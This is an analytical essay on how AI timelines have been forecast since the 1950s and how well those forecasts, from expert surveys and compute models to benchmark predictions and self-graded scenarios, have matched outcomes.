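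A scorer would need a baseline, and Turchi's observation suggests a crude one. If people have waited A years for something and we know nothing else, a common rule puts the chance that it will arrive in the next t years at t / (A + t). This implies an even chance that it will arrive before the wait doubles. People have waited 71 years since Bhabha's speech, so the rule gives a chance of 8/79, or about 10%, that a fusion plant will be on the grid by 2034.

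The rule does not account for developments since 1955, including ignition, better magnets and billions of dollars of private investment, so a well-informed forecaster ought to beat it. If a company gives itself a 70% chance of connecting a plant by 2034, its Brier score would be 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The rule's 10% forecast would score 0.81 and 0.01 respectively, with lower scores being better.

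## How AI timelines have been forecast since the 1950s

In 1957, two years after Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion within two decades, the economist Herbert Simon said in a talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, write music that critics admired and prove an important new theorem. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk the next year. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

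These early predictions were the opinions of individual researchers. Later forecasters surveyed thousands of researchers or calculated a date from the growth of computing power.

### Simon, Minsky and their critics

In a 1960 essay, reprinted in 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced the best-known early predictions to their sources, thinks this one is less extreme in context. Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving machines. But he was relying on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people can keep some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. The context therefore doesn't weaken his technical claim, which was plainly wrong whether the twenty years are counted from 1960 or 1965.

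Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". Critics more often cite a 1970 *Life* magazine article that quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which Minsky denied saying. A colleague who had spent time with the journalist said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. The article also said that a robot could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled sharing a colleague's view that AI would take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it is from 1981.

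Unlike most of the others, the mathematician I. J. Good gave ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989. This assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he predicted that machines would start designing better machines in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was about 15 years later than the central date of his 1959 forecast.

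Some people were sceptical at the time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that programs built from explicit rules could not reproduce the way people understand situations. Muehlhauser expected to find the report weak, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about 1960s methods, for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he can't know whether it would have persuaded him without hindsight. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued less convincingly that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's ruled out machine intelligence, but did not explain why it wouldn't also rule out human intelligence.

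Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, came closer than either to describing what happened later. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer in which no single component does a simple, describable job, which is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he warned that most predictions are far too conservative, because people extend trends in a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

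Most early AI researchers published no predicted dates, and those with doubts had less reason to write about their views. The best evidence of what early researchers thought is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of the respondents, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. No such computer existed in 2022, so the largest and most cautious group was right.

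Simon and Minsky were therefore more optimistic than most of their colleagues, and their predictions are a poor guide to what the field believed. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three by individuals about human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. The common belief that AI forecasters have always promised too much relies heavily on forecasts made by a few people over less than twenty years.

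### Always twenty years away?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from the 1950s. They reported that more than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. The second finding came from a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts found and Armstrong and Sotala accepted. In the corrected data, people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps only because optimists choose to work on it.

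The 15-to-25-year cluster resembles the joke that fusion is always decades away. Under Platt's law, the AI version of the joke, forecasts always put AI about 30 years away. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that people who know nothing about when AI will arrive might still choose such a number because it is soon enough to interest the listener, but far enough off that the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check.

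The collection is too narrow to show that forecasters follow Platt's law. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 forecasts, and 46 of them came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 by people whom one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists had co-founded the institute whose contractors assembled the collection. When so many forecasts come from the same two years, we can't tell whether forecasters tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead or around 2032. To test the law, we need to ask similar people the same question in different years.

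### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an early survey, found that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts has run the longest series of such surveys, starting in 2016. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks nearly all the same questions each time.

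The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI. The last column shows the same for "full automation of labor", which is defined similarly but covers every occupation instead of every task.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first put the 2022 survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2059, and later data cleaning moved it by a year. The survey's fourth wave, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and its results came out in 2026.

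The HLMI date does not support Platt's law. It was 45 years away in 2016, about 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while HLMI moved 13 years and full automation 48. If respondents had based their HLMI and full automation forecasts on their task forecasts, we would expect the changes to be more alike. It seems more likely that their general impression of AI had changed.

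Only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views would have no special reason to reply. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the combined date slightly earlier. Grace, who leads the surveys, calls the forecasts "rough estimates".

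### How the wording moves the date

Half of the respondents estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The two versions should give the same answer, but in 2023 responses to the first implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, while responses to the second implied a 50% chance within 17 years. AI Impacts doesn't know which is more accurate and gives them equal weight.

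The organisers then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, although two of the three think HLMI probably won't have arrived by then.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 survey answers, using the median instead of the average and combining the questions about tasks and occupations. This gave a 50% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2073, 26 years later than the published date. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and would prefer people to quote a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even that range hides most of the disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to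 a 60% chance by 2048.

The definition makes the largest difference to the forecast. In 2023 the forecast date was 2047 for machines that can do every task (HLMI) and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation (full automation). Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so a more cautious group answering one of them can't explain the gap.

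*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for why respondents expected HLMI sooner than the automation of all occupations. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had tried to think of the last job that machines would take over. Picturing a surgeon may make automation seem harder than reading the words "every task" does. Respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would use the machines, although they were instructed not to.

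The HLMI date also conflicts with other answers in the same survey. Respondents thought it would take 27 years, until 2050, for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics. People work on such problems, so a machine that can do every human task must be able to solve them too. But the combined forecast for HLMI was 2047, three years earlier. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, but the combined forecasts can't both be right.

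Definitions vary even more from one forecasting group to another. Lee compares a 2050 forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel with a 2028 forecast from Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario. The panel's date is for AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Kokotajlo's is for a system that can do all the coding at an AI company. Part of the 22-year gap is a difference of opinion, but one person could consistently make both forecasts, because an AI company could automate its coding long before machines could do the work of doctors and lawyers.

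### Checking the milestones

The surveys also asked when AI would reach specific milestones. In 2023 Alexander graded the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey against the year by which the experts had given each an even chance of being reached. He counted six that came earlier than expected and six that came later or were overdue. AI could write a high-school history essay in 2023, the year the median expert had given. But it couldn't yet fold laundry as well as people or beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which the experts had expected by about 2021.

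The 2022 panel did much worse on the same questions. Nine of the 32 milestones had happened by the time Alexander graded the forecasts, and all nine came earlier than the panel had forecast. Eight came before the dates by which the panel had given them a 10% chance of happening. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect about three of the 32 to come that early, so eight is already too many.

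AI had already reached some of those milestones before the survey. A poker program beat top professionals in 2019, but the experts surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the experts had put four to ten years away. The experts also predicted the order poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between when they expected AI to achieve tasks and when it did.

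Alexander thinks the 2016 panel may have been lucky. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of a typical milestone slipped by three years. It wouldn't have slipped if the experts had kept to their dates, and it would have slipped by six years if they had always given the same number of years until the milestone. The three-year slip would fit with people forecasting partly by picking a reasonable-sounding distance, such as five years for a task of medium difficulty. Five years happened to be about right in 2016, but by 2022 many such tasks were only months away.

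The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. The 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, the 2022 panel in 2037 and the 2023 panel in 2045. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

The 2024 survey asked again when AI would solve famous open problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

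A median 28 years too late is a serious error, but it concerns only one question, and errors about mathematics may tell us little about physical work. In 2023 the researchers forecast that AI was 17 years away from being able to wire a new house, which nobody can check yet. HLMI includes wiring houses as well as proving theorems, so its date depends on whichever task takes longest. The researchers' forecasts could therefore be far too late for mathematics but about right, or even too early, for HLMI.

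### Calculating a date from computing power

Muehlhauser found three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. In all three, they estimated the computing power of the human brain and worked out when computers would match it. Forecasts of this kind are now common, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of recent ones, and of prediction markets, in the 2030s.

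The most influential forecast was the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. She made several guesses from biology, or "anchors", including the computation in a human brain and all the computation in animals' brains over the history of evolution, then weighted and combined them.

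She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow. This depended on how much companies would spend, how quickly chips would get cheaper and how quickly better algorithms would get more out of each calculation. Multiplying the three together gives the yearly growth in "effective" computation. If that growth were constant, the waiting time would be

years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth)

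If the largest training run has to grow by a factor of a trillion and effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, this takes 12 / log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years. Cotra's full model also included an eventual slowdown in growth and a range of possible computation requirements. Its median date for AI that could transform the economy was about 2053.

In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs to a later version of the model against data that the research group Epoch had collected for 2020 to 2025. The table gives the assumed and actual growth as yearly multiples.

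| Input | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective computation | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well, and so had anticipated the building of giant data centres. About three-quarters of the error, measured on the logarithmic scale that the formula uses, came from algorithms. She had relied mainly on one paper, in which researchers found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. But progress was faster at the frontier, where more improvements remained to be found. She had said in the report that algorithmic progress was the input she had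 spent the least time on.

Under the formula, the forecast depended heavily on the growth rate. A trillion-fold increase takes about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth a year, compared with 22 at the slower rate. A requirement ten times higher would add only about one year at the faster rate and two at the slower. Critics spent much of their effort on the strangest anchors, such as the evolutionary one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

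The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that the apparent complexity of Cotra's model hid its dependence on one or two doubtful numbers, though he was mainly thinking of future chip prices. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress, when ranges would have been more honest. This made the forecast too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving by the date that forecasters in 2026 typically gave. The Parkfield earthquake forecasters had a similar problem, because their 95% range allowed for scatter around a line but not for the line being wrong.

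Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, instead criticised the calculation as irrelevant, because he expected researchers to find a new approach before the 2050s. No such approach has appeared, but existing methods have advanced much faster than the report assumed, so his conclusion that 2050 was too late an estimate now looks right.

Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median to 2043. When Crox put the actual growth rates into Davidson's version, the date became 2030. Crox used data from after the original forecasts, so his result shows which inputs were wrong but is not a successful forecast. It also doesn't test the model's final assumption, that a system trained with a certain amount of computation will be able to do what people do. Forecasters who extend the trend in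 the length of tasks that AI can complete avoid guessing about brains, but they too have to choose the point on the trend that counts as AGI.

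## AI forecasts scored against outcomes since 2022

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2050 yet, but the dates of many shorter-range AI forecasts have passed. Most of these concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. At the end of that month Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. The forecasts in Steinhardt's second contest, for 2023, were also too low.

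### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much broader test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

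The organisers also asked short-range questions, partly to learn whose long-range judgement deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of those 38 concerned what AI systems could do. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

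| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event, the experts gave the outcomes about 2.8 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, on a geometric average (an information gain of 1.04 per question). The experts' 8.6% forecast for the olympiad was still far too low, with a Brier score of 0.84.

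The experts' advantage did not hold across all 38 questions, on which the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple baselines, a forecast of no change and a forecast that the trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the continued trend.

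These baselines did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about numbers that move slowly. A forecast of no change would have been very wrong for the MATH benchmark. The tournament is a good reason to compare AI forecasters with a forecast that continues the trend, but it doesn't show that such a forecast would have beaten them on the AI questions alone.

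The same people overestimated climate technology. Domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Like fusion forecasters, both groups overestimated progress in technologies that needed plants to be financed and built, but they underestimated progress in software, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology.

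The organisers found no link between short-range accuracy and views on long-range risk, with all correlations close to zero. People who forecast the 2024 price of hydrogen well were about as worried about human extinction as those who forecast it badly, so the results don't show which camp a government should believe about 2100.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In December 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast the state of AI a year later. It recruited 421 participants, mostly through its newsletter and the social network X. Epoch AI analysed the results and described the group as fairly junior. Half of the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, decades earlier than the researchers whom AI Impacts surveys.

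The last column of the table below gives the median forecast's skill score, which compares the size of its error with that of a forecast of no change.

| Question | Latest figure | Median forecast | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
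| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although "no change" is an easy baseline to beat when the best score on a benchmark can only rise. Some forecasters answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. The model raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, an interim check, separated the forecasts made before the announcement from those made after it, because later forecasters had a much smaller rise left to predict.

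Forecasts for Cybench were the least accurate among the benchmarks. Epoch read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found that some had not extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

Annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was the surprise. Many respondents assumed it would grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. The starting figure they saw was also out of date, because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. However, tripling the true end-of-2024 total of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, which would have closed less than a quarter of the gap between forecast and outcome.

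The forecasters expected public concern to rise fourfold, but it rose much less. Their forecast was far less accurate than a forecast of no change, which is a serious baseline here.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These estimates have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to tell us much. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question can't be scored.

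People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch offers a good reason, which is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades, differ mainly about what the scores mean, so better benchmark forecasts won't settle their disagreement.

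### Time horizons and the two trends

AI forecasters argue most about a baseline from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

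The first four figures below come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, and the last comes from the blog Planned Obsolescence.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

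If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

horizon = current horizon × 2^(t / d).

METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI models can complete, grew 33-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, doubling about every 6.7 months. It doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, then doubled again in less than four months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. METR reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in the most recent stretch.

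A forecaster therefore had to choose between a slow trend with six years of data behind it and a fast one with a year or two. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the slow trend gives a horizon of about 18 hours at the end of 2026, and the fast one gives about 47. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the "biological anchors" report, put her median at 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low.

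The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as an attempt to track what experts and the public believe about AI. When the institute opened its eighth survey on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was an hour and a half. The table shows the median forecasts for the end of 2026 and the doubling time each implies.

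| Forecaster | Forecast 80% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |
| AI experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Benjamin Todd | 6 hours | 4.2 months |

The experts and superforecasters had in effect chosen the slow trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. With more than seven months to go, that was above the public's forecast and close to those of the experts and superforecasters. Todd, a writer on AI and LEAP panellist, wrote in October that his forecast seemed on track.

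Some of the jump on 8 May reflects release timing. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so the record score stays flat for months and then jumps. A forecaster who expected a smooth curve could look badly wrong in May and right by December. Timing matters less for forecasts of the highest score by a given date, because a record can't fall back to the trend.

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proposed that METR's time-horizon data fit an S-shaped curve that was about to level off. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so forecasting 18 seconds for a model that manages 9 is as large an error as forecasting four hours for a model that manages two. The S-shaped fit minimises errors in the horizon itself, so the few recent models with long horizons largely determine its shape. Both fits used all the available data, so the comparison was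 retrospective. The paper called only for taking a plateau seriously and checking later which curve forecast better. Over the next three months the horizon kept growing quickly, which counts against a plateau in early 2026.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks by putting them and the models on a single scale of capability. A straight line through the models released since 2023 still underestimated the latest year's progress. Including models back to 2019 lowered the slope to 0.42 units a year and made the underestimate larger. A longer record usually improves a forecast of the average earthquake rate, but the older AI data described a period of slower progress.

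### LEAP and Todd's scorecard

FrontierMath is the clearest case of LEAP forecasts that were too low. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he forecast that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most of the panel. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

Part of his explanation is that he had treated the score as if it rose in a straight line. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, where a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. If the odds of solving a problem double at regular intervals, a score that starts at 2% goes to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. The first three doublings add 12 points and the next three add 43, so a forecaster who saw only the early scores and added a few points a year would predict scores that were far too low.

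But even the S-curve forecast depends on its starting point. The odds of a correct answer roughly doubled between o3's 24% in December 2024 and the 40.7% reached a year later, and at that pace the score would have been only about 55% by September 2026. A curve starting from the 2% recorded just before o3 gives about 89%, much closer to the actual 94%. As with Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts, the baseline changes how accurate the forecast looks, and nobody had chosen one beforehand.

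The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the median expert had expected about two. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's true success rate was probably between 15% and 58%, so the 2026 forecast was clearly too low, but we can't tell by how much.

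Todd found that, over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and he suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027, which he counts as a bad miss because OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. His forecast gets a log score of 2.66, where lower is better, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.69.

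He says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the slow and fast trends because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the recent speed-up would last. That was reasonable, since a forecaster who can't tell which trend will hold should give weight to both, even though the forecast will look too slow if the fast trend continues. It is fairer to criticise forecasters whose ranges left out the fast trend altogether.

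### Forecasters who graded themselves

The *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. It contains many dated numbers, so outsiders can check it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the first year themselves in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each number, they calculated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means that reality moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then revised it to about 75% in July 2026.

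| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| OpenAI valued at $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it set for January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months (21 / 0.65) and fall in December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that they estimate mid-2028 for full automation of coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

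The pace figure depends on how they average. Averaging within each category of prediction and then across categories gives 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain why they prefer the first method, but they could see both results when they chose it.

The forecasters sometimes also had to decide which forecast to grade. The time-horizon graph they published with the scenario contained an error. Progress on the 80% horizon was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as the curve their model should have produced. Progress in how much AI speeds up AI research was slow relative to the forecast, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. An earthquake testing centre would have scored the published graph, as the Japanese centre did with Zechar's faulty program,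 and entered the corrected one as a new forecast.

Cotra also graded her own forecasts. She came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, though her benchmark forecasts were mostly too high, with FrontierMath the main exception. Her revenue forecast was too low, at about $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion.

For 2026 she set ten tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of completing each of five by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August she reported interim results in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Of the easier five, AI had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad and probably made a passable visual novel. It had not clearly organised a child's birthday party or made a coherent four-minute video. Of the harder five, she counted one, publishing a paper in a top mathematics journal, as beaten "in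 spirit" because AI agents had proved new theorems, even if they might not write them up well.

She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that about four easy tasks and one hard one would be completed by 31 December. By 13 August, three easy tasks and perhaps one hard one had been completed. That is ahead of schedule, but ten tasks are too few to measure by how much. Two AI models, Fable and Sol, helped her judge the results, and she decided when they disagreed. She also noted that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so her list may make progress look faster than it is.

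### Where the forecasts were too high

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low since 2021, with scattered exceptions. One is SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose more slowly in 2025 than either the AI Digest forecasters or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Epoch found no convincing reason for the slower rise, since different models had together solved 87% of the problems.

Revenue forecasts have more consistently been too low. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which he now thinks may be too high.

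AI's effects on the public and the economy followed a different pattern. Public concern rose less than expected in 2025. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment by late 2026, and he judges that they were right. The share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 was higher than most had forecast, at 5.7% against 4%, but both figures are small. Extrapolating from the surprise in mathematics to the whole economy would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

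Overestimates are easiest to find in public promises. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of what it calls the loudest predictions about AI, and had settled five by September. The prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI smarter than any human would arrive in 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

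The ledger's 20% success rate may be compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. A prediction that comes true six months late is a failure in the ledger but a small error in Todd's analysis. The ledger also selects claims for their boldness, so its five cases are better evidence of which predictions become famous than of how forecasters perform in general. Much the same is true of Simon's and Minsky's predictions from the 1960s.

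### How many separate tests

All these results come from very few independent events. The superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI outcomes in the persuasion tournament were 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. Better language models helped to produce all four outcomes, so they were not independent. If they had been, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000, and we could conclude that the superforecasters had seriously misjudged AI. If the four had to happen together or not at all, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43, which is still a bad miss but much weaker evidence of misjudgment.

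Economists have the same problem when an oil shock spoils several overlapping forecasts at once. In AI, the shock was probably the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems in steps. These models helped raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within months of each other, and helped companies sell more. Twenty forecasts that missed for this reason therefore provide little more evidence than one. A forecaster who expected fast progress for a poor reason would have scored well on nearly all of them.

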